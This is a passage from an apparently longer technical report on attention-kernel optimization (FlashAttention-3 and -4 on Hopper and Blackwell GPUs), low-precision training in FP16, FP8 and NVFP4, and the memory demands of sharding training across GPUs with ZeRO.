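On the H100, a chip from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, the same code reached at most 335 TFLOP/s, about a third of the chip's peak. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) attributes part of the shortfall to the code's older tensor-core instructions. The more basic problem was that FlashAttention-2 made little use of the H100's ability to do several things at once. A warp on the H100 can start a matrix multiplication or a memory copy, then carry on with other instructions while separate hardware finishes the job.

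Attention's softmax requires exponentials, and an H100 can compute only about 3.9 trillion of them per second, compared with 989 TFLOP/s of 16-bit matrix multiplication. With a head dimension of 128, each attention score takes 512 FLOPs of matrix multiplication and one exponential, so the exponentials take about half as long as the multiplications. A kernel that alternates between the two leaves the tensor cores idle for about a third of the time.

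FlashAttention-3 gives different warps different jobs, a technique called warp specialization. Some warps only copy keys and values into shared memory. They need few registers, so the kernel reassigns most of theirs to the warps that do the arithmetic. Those warps form groups of 128 threads, and while one group computes its softmax, the tensor cores work on the other group's multiplications. Within each group, the kernel also starts multiplying the next block of keys before it has finished the softmax of the current one. In a test with 8,448 tokens, the full kernel ran at 661 TFLOP/s. Speed fell to 570 TFLOP/s without warp specialization and to 582 without the overlap inside each group.

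The best result was 740 TFLOP/s in FP16, or 75% of peak, and the forward pass was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as with FlashAttention-2. An FP8 mode covers only the forward pass and gives each block of numbers its own scale factor to limit rounding errors. It came close to 1.2 PFLOP/s, only about 60% of the FP8 peak. FP8 doubles the speed of the tensor cores but not of the exponentials, which then take as long as the multiplications.

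### What changed on Blackwell

The B200 created the same imbalance in 16-bit arithmetic, because its tensor cores became faster while its exponential units did not. Zadouri and colleagues list these rates for a single SM:

| Per SM and clock cycle | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit tensor-core FLOPs | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Exponentials | 16 | 16 |
| Bytes read from shared memory | 128 | 128 |

The B200 has 148 SMs and the H100 has 132, so the chip as a whole gained about 12% in exponentials and shared-memory bandwidth.

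Consider a tile of 128 queries by 128 keys with a head dimension of 128. Each of the two matrix products needs 2 × 128³ FLOPs, about 8.4 million in total, which takes 2,048 cycles on an H100 and 1,024 on a B200. The tile also needs 128 × 128 = 16,384 exponentials, which take 1,024 cycles on either chip. A kernel that ran the matrix products and exponentials one after the other would need 3,072 cycles on the H100 and 2,048 on the B200, so doubling the speed of the tensor cores would make it only 1.5 times as fast. With perfect overlap, the speedup would be 2, but the tensor cores and the exponential units on the B200 would both have to be busy in every cycle.

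Shared memory traffic limits the speed of the backward pass. On a B200, the five matrix multiplications for a tile take 2,560 cycles and the exponentials take 1,024. Moving the data through shared memory takes 3,328 cycles, 30% longer than the multiplications.

FlashAttention-3 can't run on a B200 because Blackwell chips lack Hopper's tensor-core instruction. NVIDIA has changed this instruction repeatedly. *TLX* (Guan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of threads cooperating on one tensor-core operation grew from 8 on the V100 to 32 on the A100 and 128 on the H100. On Blackwell, two thread blocks can share an operation. *GPU-Tile-Sim* (2026) simulated a version of FlashAttention-3 adapted to the B200 and still found it slower than FlashAttention-4, because Blackwell performs better with larger units of work and more independent pipeline stages.

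### How FlashAttention-4 works

On Blackwell, each thread block processes two tiles of 128 queries and alternates between them, as in FlashAttention-3. Blackwell's tensor cores write their results to tensor memory, whereas Hopper's write to registers, which are scarce. This change allows larger tiles and lets the tensor cores run ahead. With a head dimension of 128, the two output tiles fill half of tensor memory. The other half holds two tiles of scores, which the softmax weights later overwrite. Two groups of 128 threads compute the softmax, one row per thread, and take turns so that they don't compete for the exponential units. A third group rescales the output in tensor memory, so the softmax doesn't have to wait for that step.

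**Exponentials.** The kernel computes some of the exponentials on the units for ordinary arithmetic. It first turns each exponential into a power of two, then splits the power into a whole number and a fraction between 0 and 1. For example, 2^(−1.5) is 2^(−2) × 2^(0.5). Multiplying by 2^(−2) only means changing the exponent bits of a floating-point number. For the fraction f, the kernel uses a polynomial:

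2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

For f = 0.5 this gives 1.41409, while the correct value is 1.41421. The error is at most about 0.009%, while rounding the result to BF16 can add an error of up to 0.4%. The polynomial needs extra registers, so the kernel uses it for only 10 to 25% of the scores. At 25%, the exponential units spend 768 cycles on a tile instead of 1,024.

**Rescaling.** The online softmax rescales its running sum and output whenever a larger score appears. FlashAttention-4 does this only when the maximum has risen enough for the correction factor to exceed 256. Otherwise it keeps subtracting the old maximum. The result is still correct because the same factor appears in both the output and the sum that divides it. In the earlier example, with scores (1, 3) and (2, 5) and values from 10 to 40, the kernel would keep subtracting 3. The sum would then be e⁻² + 1 + e⁻¹ +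 e² = 8.892 and the weighted total 327.95. Dividing the total by the sum gives 36.88, as before.

In the backward pass, the main change is to move less data through shared memory. The kernel keeps more intermediate results in tensor memory and uses Blackwell's option to run one multiplication across two SMs, each of which loads only half of one input. These changes cut the shared-memory time from 3,328 cycles to 2,688, only 5% more than the multiplications take, and halve the number of times thread blocks add their contributions to the query gradients in HBM. The blocks normally add these in whatever order they finish, so rounding makes the results differ slightly from run to run. A deterministic mode fixes the order, which helps with debugging, and runs at 75–90% of normal speed.

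A causal mask stops tokens from attending to later ones, so the last queries in a text involve far more keys than the first. FlashAttention-4 schedules the longest jobs first so that no streaming multiprocessor (SM) is still working on one after the others have finished. This scheduling also works on older chips, and it made ordinary attention 4 to 8% faster on an H200.

### Measured speed

Zadouri and colleagues report that FlashAttention-4 reached up to 1,613 TFLOP/s on the B200, or 71% of the chip's peak. Its forward pass was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of tuned kernels, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version that used B200-specific instructions. They tested single kernels in BF16 on sequences of 1,024 to 32,768 tokens, with 32,768 tokens in each batch. NVIDIA has since added many of the same techniques to cuDNN, and newer versions are about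 as fast as FlashAttention-4.

Each rewrite has brought the best-case figure back to between 71 and 75% of peak, but training seldom runs under best-case conditions. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026), in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, timed a slightly modified FlashAttention-4 on a B200 with a head dimension of 128. Their results correspond to these shares of peak throughput:

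| Tokens | Forward, no mask | Forward, causal mask | Backward, no mask | Backward, causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 61% | 32% | 37% | 22% |
| 8,192 | 69% | 61% | 59% | 52% |
| 32,768 | 70% | 67% | 56% | 60% |

Language models train with a causal mask, and the backward pass takes 2.5 times as many FLOPs as the forward pass. At 8,192 tokens, the combined training figure for both passes is therefore about 54%.

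A kernel can also need retuning within a single generation of chips. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes exponentials twice as fast as the B200, so approximating them with a polynomial is less useful. According to *MpFA* (2026), kernels written for Blackwell's consumer chips can't fully exploit the data-centre versions, which have tensor memory. On the GB10, a small Blackwell chip with about 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth, *Sawtooth Wavefront Reordering* (Zhu, Pan and Ding, 2026) found that the shared cache was too small to hold the keys and values for texts longer than about 80,000 tokens. The kernel read them from first to last for every block of queries, so the cache had usually dropped the early ones before the next pass needed them. Reading in alternating directions raised throughput by 13% without a mask and by 60% with a causal mask.

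### Where compilers fell behind

Higher-level tools can spare programmers much of this work. In Triton, a programmer describes what happens to one tile of data, and the compiler handles the threads, memory movement and synchronization. FlexAttention, part of PyTorch, automates more. For example, a researcher who wants each token to attend only to the previous 1,000 tokens writes a few lines of Python, and the software generates a fused kernel.

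A compiler can only use the hardware features its developers have added support for. Guan and colleagues call the resulting delay "compiler catch-up". FlexAttention originally ran at about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed on Hopper. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports that this had fallen to about 60% by 2026, even though both had improved, and that the gap was much larger on Blackwell. Standard Triton gives every warp in a thread block the same program, but the fastest kernels need some warps to load data and others to compute the softmax.

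Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 in CuTe-DSL, an NVIDIA language embedded in Python. Programmers must still write the pipeline themselves, and the language mainly shortens compilation. The forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for FlashAttention-3, which used C++. PyTorch's developers have since made FlexAttention insert users' code into FlashAttention-4, and this version is 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as the Triton one. However, users now have to work within some of the hardware's constraints. On Blackwell, FlexAttention can skip masked scores only in blocks of 256 by 128, up from 128 by 128, because the kernel processes two tiles of queries at a time.

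TLX, developed mainly at Meta, extends Triton so that programmers can assign jobs to groups of warps themselves and leave the rest to the compiler. Stashuk and colleagues used it to write an attention kernel that was on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on a B200, although it was 1.5% slower in the forward pass with a causal mask. Without a mask, it reached 1,787 TFLOP/s, or 79% of peak. The gains came from ideas that would also work in CuTe-DSL, so they don't take the result as evidence that TLX is the better language.

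One of those ideas was to subtract a fixed number, instead of a running maximum, from the scores, which removes all rescaling when there is no mask. Another was a cruder formula for the exponentials. Together with other shortcuts, they raised the largest relative error in the query gradients from 0.2% to 1.5%. The fixed number works only while the scores stay within a certain range, so the kernel's correctness depends on the scores a model produces. Stashuk and colleagues tested the kernel on random inputs, not in a training run.

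### From new chip to tuned kernel

NVIDIA announced the A100 in May 2020, the H100 in March 2022 and the B200 in March 2024. FlashAttention-2 came out 38 months after the A100 was announced, and FlashAttention-3 came out 28 months after the H100 was. Zadouri and colleagues first released code for FlashAttention-4 around July 2025, 16 months after the B200's announcement, and published the paper in March 2026. Users waited less than this, because chips go on sale months after their announcement and cuDNN offered fast attention on both Hopper and Blackwell before the matching version of FlashAttention was released.

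Soi, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Software Pipelining and Warp Specialization for Tensor Core GPUs*, note that FlashAttention-3 was developed a year after Hopper's release and argue that this delay wasted a great deal of computing time. Their program, Twill, takes a short description of the attention loop and how long each operation takes on a given chip. A constraint solver then works out when each operation should start and which warps should run it. Twill produced the same schedules as FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4 and proved them optimal for its model of each chip. Kernels that used these schedules came within 1% of the speed of hand-tuned ones.

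Twill only arranges the operations it receives. It would not have replaced exponentials with a polynomial or eliminated most rescaling as unnecessary, since both change the calculation itself. Improving on FlashAttention-4 takes deep hardware expertise and many rounds of debugging and profiling, according to *AVO* (2026), which gives that work to coding agents.

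## Training with fewer bits per number

Faster attention kernels change the result of a calculation only by small rounding differences. Shorter number formats round much more coarsely, but they can speed up most of a model's matrix multiplications, not just those in attention. Developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit training after 2017 and began training large open models in 8 bits around 2024. In 2026, NVIDIA trained a 550-billion-parameter model largely in 4 bits. Each reduction in precision needed new safeguards, and some failures appeared only after trillions of tokens of training.

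### What shorter numbers save

Halving the bits per number saves memory as well as HBM traffic. The weights of a model with 8 billion parameters take up 32 GB in FP32, 16 GB in BF16 and 8 GB in FP8.

Peak throughput doubles because the circuit that multiplies two mantissas grows roughly with the square of their length, so chip designers can fit more short multipliers than long ones into the same area. Only chips with these shorter multipliers get the speedup. An A100 can store FP8 numbers, but it has no FP8 tensor cores and must convert them to a longer format before multiplying.

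In mixed-precision training, developers use a short number format for most arithmetic and a longer one for a few sensitive quantities. Converting numbers to a shorter format is called quantization. Developers mainly quantize the linear layers, which multiply their inputs by a weight matrix and account for most of a model's FLOPs. Each linear layer needs three matrix multiplications per training step. The forward pass multiplies the inputs by the weights. The backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the weights to get the gradient of the inputs, and by the inputs to get the gradient of the weights.

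### 16 bits: master weights and loss scaling

In *Mixed Precision Training*, Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) trained image, speech and language models in FP16 and matched FP32 accuracy without changing any other settings. Their method has three safeguards, although not every model needed all three.

One technique is to keep a master copy of the weights in FP32. FP16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so if a weight is 1 and the optimizer adds 0.0001, the result rounds back to 1. After 10,000 such steps the weight should be 2, but it is still 1. The master copy records each small change, and the training code makes a fresh FP16 copy from it for every forward and backward pass. A Mandarin speech recognition model had an 80% relative loss of accuracy without a master copy. The two copies together take 6 bytes per weight instead of the 4 that FP32 needs, but total memory use still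 fell by about half, because most of the memory held intermediate results, which were stored in FP16.

Another safeguard is to add up products in FP32. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many terms, and small terms can be lost to rounding when the running total is large. If a chip adds 4,096 ones in FP16, the total stops at 2,048, because FP16 cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it back down. NVIDIA's V100 introduced tensor cores that multiply FP16 numbers and accumulate the results in FP32.

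Loss scaling keeps small gradients from rounding to zero in FP16. The smallest positive FP16 number is 2⁻²⁴, so a gradient of 2⁻²⁷ rounds to zero. If the training code multiplies the loss by 1,024 (2¹⁰) before the backward pass, the chain rule multiplies every gradient by the same factor. The gradient becomes 2⁻¹⁷, which FP16 can represent. The code then converts it to FP32 and divides by 1,024 to recover 2⁻²⁷. The factor can't be arbitrarily large, because the scaled gradients can't exceed FP16's maximum of 65,504. With a factor of 1,024, any gradient above about 64 would exceed that limit.

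Narang and colleagues found from histograms of an object detector's gradients that many were too small for FP16, while much of the format's upper range was unused. Without scaling, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling. Scaling the gradients up by a factor of 8 was enough for the detector to score 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in FP32.

Training software now usually adjusts the scaling factor automatically. In the procedure described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the software skips an update and lowers the factor if a gradient overflows, then raises the factor after a certain number of steps without an overflow. A fixed factor may not be enough. In a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every gradient in a network's first layer vanished without scaling, and more than a third still vanished with a factor of 65,536.

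BF16 made loss scaling unnecessary because it has as many exponent bits as FP32. The smallest number it can represent at full precision is about 10⁻³⁸, far below 2⁻²⁷ (about 7 × 10⁻⁹). But its lower precision makes the master copy more important. Adding less than about 0.004 to a BF16 weight of 1 leaves it unchanged, whereas in FP16 the threshold is about 0.0005.

### 8 bits: one scale factor or many

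FP8 has so little range that kernels have to rescale numbers before converting them. The E4M3 variant covers magnitudes from about 0.002 to 448, a ratio of roughly 230,000. E5M2's ratio is nearly 4 billion, but its rounding errors are twice as large. Early FP8 recipes used E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2 in the backward pass. They often scaled each tensor (a matrix or larger array of numbers) by a single factor that moved its largest value to the format's maximum.

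A single scaling factor fails when a tensor contains outliers. Suppose one value is 1,000 and all the others are near 0.001. To fit 1,000 into E4M3, the kernel multiplies every value by 0.448. The ordinary values become about 0.00045, which is less than half the smallest positive E4M3 number, so they all round to zero. E5M2 has enough range to represent them, but with errors of up to about 11%.

Block scaling limits the damage by giving each block of, say, 128 numbers its own scale factor. The outlier's 127 neighbours still round to zero, but the other blocks are unaffected. Their largest values are near 0.001, so each gets a factor of around 448,000 and stores its values to within about 6%. E5M2's extra range is then less useful, because numbers in the same small block usually differ less in size than numbers across the whole tensor.

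DeepSeek used block scaling for DeepSeek-V3, which it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company's *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes it as the first large open-source model to use FP8 in training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives these formats:

| Quantity | Format |
|---|---|
| Inputs to the three matrix multiplications of a linear layer | FP8, normally E4M3 |
| Scale factors for activations (the layers' intermediate results) | One per 128 consecutive values of one token |
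| Scale factors for weights | One per block of 128 × 128 |
| Running sums in matrix multiplications | FP32 after every 128 products |
| Embeddings, output layer, normalization, attention, and the gates that route tokens | BF16 or FP32 |
| Master weights and accumulated gradients | FP32 |
| The optimizer's running averages | BF16 |

DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, whose tensor cores keep only about 14 bits in the running sum when they add up FP8 products. When DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices with 4,096 terms per sum, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek's kernel therefore moves the partial sums to the general-purpose units after every 128 terms, multiplies them by the scale factors and adds them in FP32. One group of warps does this while another continues the multiplications on the tensor cores.

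DeepSeek compared the recipe with BF16 by training a 16-billion-parameter model on 1.33 trillion tokens and a 230-billion-parameter model on about 0.9 trillion. The loss differed by less than 0.25% in both cases, which the company considers within the normal variation between runs. Each test used less than a tenth as many tokens as the final run.

The backward pass needs some matrices transposed, with rows and columns swapped, so the kernel has to regroup the numbers and quantize them again. Square blocks would avoid this, but when DeepSeek used 128 × 128 blocks for the activation gradients, the 16-billion-parameter model diverged after about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek's explanation is that gradients differ greatly in size from one token to another. A square block groups gradients from 128 tokens, so if one token has large gradients, the smaller gradients of the others can be rounded to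 zero.

*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek's need for custom kernels suggests earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money. In the earlier work it lists, the finest scaling used one scale factor per row. Blackwell chips have since made block scaling easier because their tensor cores apply the scale factors themselves. The chips' standard 8-bit format, MXFP8, uses one scale factor for every 32 numbers.

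### 4 bits: NVIDIA's recipe

The largest FP4 number, 6, is only 12 times the smallest positive one, 0.5. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format therefore uses blocks of just 16 numbers. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in this format.

NVFP4 scales numbers at two levels. The kernel first multiplies the whole tensor by an FP32 factor that moves its largest value to 2,688, which is 6 × 448. It then gives each block its own factor in E4M3. If the largest value in a block is 3.3 after the first step, dividing by 6 gives 0.55, which rounds to 0.5625 in E4M3. The kernel divides the block by 0.5625, so the largest value becomes 5.87 and rounds to 6. Multiplying 6 by 0.5625 gives 3.375, an error of 2.3%. Without the tensor-level factor, the block factors for very small gradients would round to zero.

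The competing format MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 numbers, and its scale factors must be powers of two. For a block whose largest value is 3.3, the factor would normally round up from 0.55 to 1. The 3.3 then becomes 3, an error of 9%, and the block doesn't use the values 4 and 6. NVIDIA compared the formats by training a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Compared with BF16, the loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

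Scaling alone did not make 4-bit training stable. NVIDIA added four other techniques.

The first is to keep some layers in BF16. Training diverged when every linear layer used FP4, and the last layers were the most sensitive. The 12-billion-parameter model kept 16% of its linear layers in BF16, mostly at the end. Attention, the embeddings and the output layer also stayed in higher-precision formats.

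Random Hadamard transforms spread out outliers. A Hadamard matrix consists of +1s and −1s, and multiplying a block of 16 numbers by such a matrix replaces each number with a signed sum of all 16, divided by 4. A block with one value of 16 and fifteen zeros turns into sixteen values of 4 or −4. When matrices A and B are multiplied, the transform H cancels out because (AH)(HᵀB) = AB, so only rounding affects the product. The kernel also flips some signs at random. Without these flips, sixteen equal values of 4 would turn into a single outlier of 16. NVIDIA applies the transform only when computing the gradient of the weights.

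NVIDIA gives each 16 × 16 block of weights one scale factor, so that the weights round to the same values in the forward and backward passes. The two passes read the weight matrix in different directions, so blocks of 16 consecutive weights would group them differently in each pass and round them to different values. The gradient would then be computed for a slightly different model from the one that made the prediction.

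The fourth technique, stochastic rounding, removes bias from the gradients. A value of 2.2 lies between the FP4 numbers 2 and 3. Ordinary rounding always gives 2, while stochastic rounding gives 3 with a probability of 20% and 2 otherwise, so the average is correct. But the individual errors are larger. In a smaller model, stochastic rounding of the weights or activations made training diverge.

When NVIDIA removed these techniques one at a time, partway through training the 12-billion-parameter model, the loss got worse each time. With all of them, the loss stayed within 1% of that of an FP8 version for most of training, then ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. Benchmark results were mixed:

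| Benchmark | FP8 (%) | NVFP4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.36 | 76.57 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 62.62 | 62.58 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.08 | 92.27 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 83.32 | 81.48 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 59.93 | 57.43 |
| MBPP+ (coding) | 59.11 | 55.91 |

NVIDIA suspects that the lower coding scores are due to noise, and the three-point gain on GSM8K suggests that differences of this size can be random. The higher loss is harder to dismiss. In the comparison of 4-bit formats, closing a gap of one percentage point took 36% more tokens, so closing a 1.5% gap by training longer could use up much of the time that FP4 saves.

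A solution that takes less compute is to finish the run in a longer format. Switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training closed the gap. Most of the gap came from the forward pass. Switching only that pass to BF16 reduced the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with about 6% of the run's computation in BF16.

### Larger 4-bit runs in 2026

NVIDIA used the same approach to train *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, so only 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters are active for any one token. NVIDIA kept the attention layers, the last 15% of the network and several other parts in formats with more bits per number.

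Training a full BF16 version would have been very expensive, so NVIDIA estimated the gap by taking copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and training each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. The 4-bit run's loss was less than 0.4% higher than theirs on average. This may understate the gap, because the copies had done almost all their training in 4 bits, and a model trained in BF16 from the start might have reached a lower loss.

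Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared variants of the recipe on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. After a trillion tokens, their best version's loss was less than 1.2% above the BF16 loss for the smaller model and less than 0.81% above it for the larger one. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with NVIDIA's original recipe. Changes to the backward pass helped most. They included a replacement for stochastic rounding that combines random rotations with a small correction to each block's scale. Like stochastic rounding, it is correct on average, but its individual errors are smaller.

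FP4 training still needed longer formats for some layers. The 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens when every linear layer used FP4. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) also reports a benefit from keeping some layers in a longer format. With an added correction for outliers, the loss was 0.59% above BF16 after 60 billion tokens. The gap rose to 0.66% without stochastic rounding, 0.73% without the Hadamard transforms, and 0.91% when the last four layers were also quantized.

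*Dory1.0-4B* (2026) is an exception. Its developers trained this 4-billion-parameter model on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting the first or last layers, then continued training in BF16. The model is a normalized GPT, a design that keeps many of its vectors at a fixed length, which may have prevented the outliers that cause trouble in other models. Whether a model needs longer formats may therefore depend partly on its design.

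### Speed in practice and the useful minimum

NVFP4 arithmetic is theoretically four times as fast as BF16 on a B200 and six times as fast on the later GB300, but whole training runs speed up much less. *Quartet II* (2026) reports that 4-bit training on eight B200s was 1.48 times as fast as BF16 for a model with 3.3 billion parameters and 1.68 times as fast for one with 11 billion. For *Dory1.0-4B*, the speedup was about 1.2. By Amdahl's law, making 22% of each training step four times as fast would give an overall speedup of 1.2, and making 54% four times as fast would give 1.68. The share of the step that speeds up tends to grow with model size because larger models spend more of their time in linear layers.

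Quantization also takes time. A kernel has to read the whole tensor twice to convert it to NVFP4, first to find the largest value, which sets the tensor-level scale factor, and then to convert the values.

The gain is smaller still for developers who already train in 8 bits. Thinking Machines Lab's *End‑to‑End 4‑Bit Training*, from November 2026, describes Inkling 2 Small, a model that uses NVFP4 for the forward pass of its expert layers and MXFP8 for the backward pass. Pretraining was 8% faster than with MXFP8 throughout. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates long answers and learns from their scores, was 20% faster.

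The backward pass uses 8 bits because random rounding errors affect gradients less than biased ones do. A weight's gradient averages contributions from many tokens, so random errors largely cancel out, while errors that consistently point in one direction build up.

Scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and amount of training data, express the same distinction in terms of compute. According to Agrusa and colleagues, Quartet, an earlier 4-bit training method, was based on such laws. Rounding error in the forward pass makes a model perform as if it had fewer parameters, and bias in the backward pass makes it learn as if from less data. If a format reduces the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data by 10% each, the developer has to increase both by a factor of 1/0.9 to compensate, which takes 1.23 times as many FLOPs. The format is worth using only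 if it makes training more than 1.23 times as fast.

On this account, the useful minimum number of bits depends on the chip and the recipe. If 4-bit training is 1.5 times as fast as BF16 but a poorer format needs 36% more tokens, the speedup falls to 1.10 times. The shortest formats that NVIDIA currently lists for Blackwell's tensor cores have 4 bits, so going lower would save memory but would not speed up the arithmetic.

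### How low-precision training fails

Low precision can leave the loss slightly too high throughout a run, or it can make the loss shoot up suddenly after a long period of normal training. In one well-understood case of sudden failure, Qiu and Yao traced loss explosions to biased rounding errors in FlashAttention's output O.

The errors came from keys that tied for the highest score. The kernel subtracts the highest score before taking exponentials, so each of these keys gets a weight of exactly 1, and the kernel adds their values unscaled. In one column of V that Qiu and Yao examined, almost all the values were negative. Suppose two of them are around −2.35, where BF16 numbers are 1/64 apart. Their sum is around −4.7, where BF16 numbers are 1/32 apart, so it is either a BF16 number or exactly halfway between two.

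Halfway cases would normally round up about as often as down. But the sum included tiny negative contributions from other keys, which pushed every halfway case to the more negative side. In one example, the exact sum was −4.70399, just past the midpoint of −4.703125, and it rounded to −4.71875, an error of about −0.015. When the two large values added up to a BF16 number, rounding removed only the tiny contributions. The resulting error was positive but much smaller, so the output was too negative on balance.

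These small errors carry over into D, which the backward pass computes from O. Each token's error in D adds a multiple of a certain matrix to the gradient of the query weights, and these matrices looked similar across tokens and training steps. In the hundred or so steps before the failure, the errors in D were positive on balance, so instead of cancelling out harmlessly they kept pushing the weights in the same direction until the loss exploded.

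Qiu and Yao's fix changes the number the kernel subtracts when several scores tie for the maximum. If the tied scores are 3, for example, the kernel subtracts 6 instead of 3. The tied keys then get weights of e⁻³, or about 0.05, instead of 1, and the softmax's final division cancels the difference. Multiplying by 0.05 fills the lower digits of each product, so the sums no longer land on halfway points and the rounding errors lose their bias. With this change, a small GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion under two different optimizers. Qiu and Yao tested the fix only on GPT-2 models.

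*Nemotron 3 Ultra* diverged twice during training, and the 4-bit format was not the direct cause either time. The first failure came after about 8 trillion tokens. To speed up communication between chips, NVIDIA had started accumulating the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. The model also had two extra modules that predicted tokens further ahead, each with a weight of only 0.05 in the loss. Their gradients were so small that they nearly vanished when added to the much larger main gradient. One module's loss began to spike before the main loss did. NVIDIA returned to an earlier checkpoint and to FP32 accumulation, and training stabilized.

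The second divergence came at around 16 trillion tokens. NVIDIA resumed training from a checkpoint, this time in BF16, and the loss rose in the same way, so 4-bit arithmetic at that point did not cause the divergence. Earlier 4-bit training could still have done damage, because the checkpoint came from the 4-bit run. NVIDIA never found the cause. It went back to 15 trillion tokens, began lowering the learning rate (the size of each update) earlier than planned, and ended training at 20 trillion.

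### Which remedies depended on the model's numbers

Some of the safeguards follow from the formats alone. An engineer can work out from FP16's mantissa length that rounding will erase small updates to FP16 weights. DeepSeek measured the H800's accumulation errors on random matrices. Stochastic rounding is unbiased for any input, and dynamic loss scaling only has to detect overflows.

Other remedies required engineers to look at statistics from models in training:

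- Narang and colleagues used histograms of gradients to see which values FP16 was losing.
- DeepSeek chose its activation blocks to contain outliers, and it attributed the failure of square blocks to the uneven sizes of different tokens' gradients.
- NVIDIA measured quantization errors layer by layer and found that they tended to be larger in the weight gradients of the last layers.
- Qiu and Yao tracked the sizes of weight matrices, then compared the activations and gradients in individual attention heads.
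- For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, NVIDIA examined how evenly tokens were spread among the experts and how large the activations grew, but it found only warning signs.

Low-precision training therefore depends more on a model's internal numbers than FlashAttention does. But the engineers looked at magnitudes, outliers and the direction of errors, and did not need to know what the model had learned. Qiu and Yao identified attention heads and columns that caused the explosion without working out what those heads and columns represented.

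Engineers chose many of the remaining details by training several versions and comparing the losses, which is slow and expensive. Timing a kernel takes milliseconds, but comparing 4-bit recipes can require long training runs. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. Results from small models also may not hold for larger ones. The size of the Hadamard matrix made virtually no difference to NVIDIA's model with 1.2 billion parameters, but in the model with 12 billion, a 4 × 4 matrix gave a higher loss than a 16 × 16 one.

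## Splitting a training run across many chips

Shorter number formats reduce the memory a model needs, but the largest models still need hundreds of times more than one GPU has. Developers therefore divide the model and its training data among many GPUs, which must exchange results over links much slower than their own memory. The ways of dividing a run differ mainly in what the GPUs exchange and how often.

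### What has to fit in memory

Many large models train with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up what mixed-precision training with Adam stores for each parameter:

| Quantity | Format | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the forward and backward passes | 16-bit | 2 |
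| Gradients | 16-bit | 2 |
| Master weights | FP32 | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | FP32 | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | FP32 | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.12 TB of memory. A B200 has 180 GB, so holding it takes at least seven B200s. Developers who accumulate gradients in FP32 need 18 bytes per parameter.

Activations take additional memory, which Rajbhandari and colleagues put at about 60 GB for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with a batch of 32 sequences of about 1,000 tokens. Recomputing most activations during the backward pass reduces this to about 8 GB but increases computation by 33%.

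### Data parallelism and sharding

In data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the GPUs average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce so that every copy makes the same update.

A common method of summing gradients across GPUs arranges them in a ring. The GPUs first pass partial sums around until each has the finished sum for its own share of the gradients (reduce-scatter). Then they pass the finished shares around until every GPU has all of them (all-gather). With N GPUs, each one sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients, according to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients on 64 GPUs, that is 31.5 GB per GPU. The amount each GPU sends hardly grows as more are added, and much of the exchange can happen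 during the backward pass.

Data parallelism alone fails when a full copy of the model no longer fits in one GPU's memory. On the 32 GB GPUs of 2019, the limit was about 1.4 billion parameters. Each GPU also needs at least one sequence per step, so adding GPUs eventually requires a larger batch, and beyond a certain size, a larger batch speeds up learning very little.

ZeRO removes the duplication. Each GPU permanently stores only a share, or shard, of the training state. It has three stages, which divide progressively more:

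| What the GPUs divide | Bytes per parameter on each of N GPUs | 70-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs | Traffic relative to plain data parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 1,120 GB | 1 |
| Master weights and running averages (stage 1) | 4 + 12/N | 293 GB | 1 |
| Gradients as well (stage 2) | 2 + 14/N | 155 GB | 1 |
| 16-bit weights as well (stage 3) | 16/N | 17.5 GB | 1.5 |

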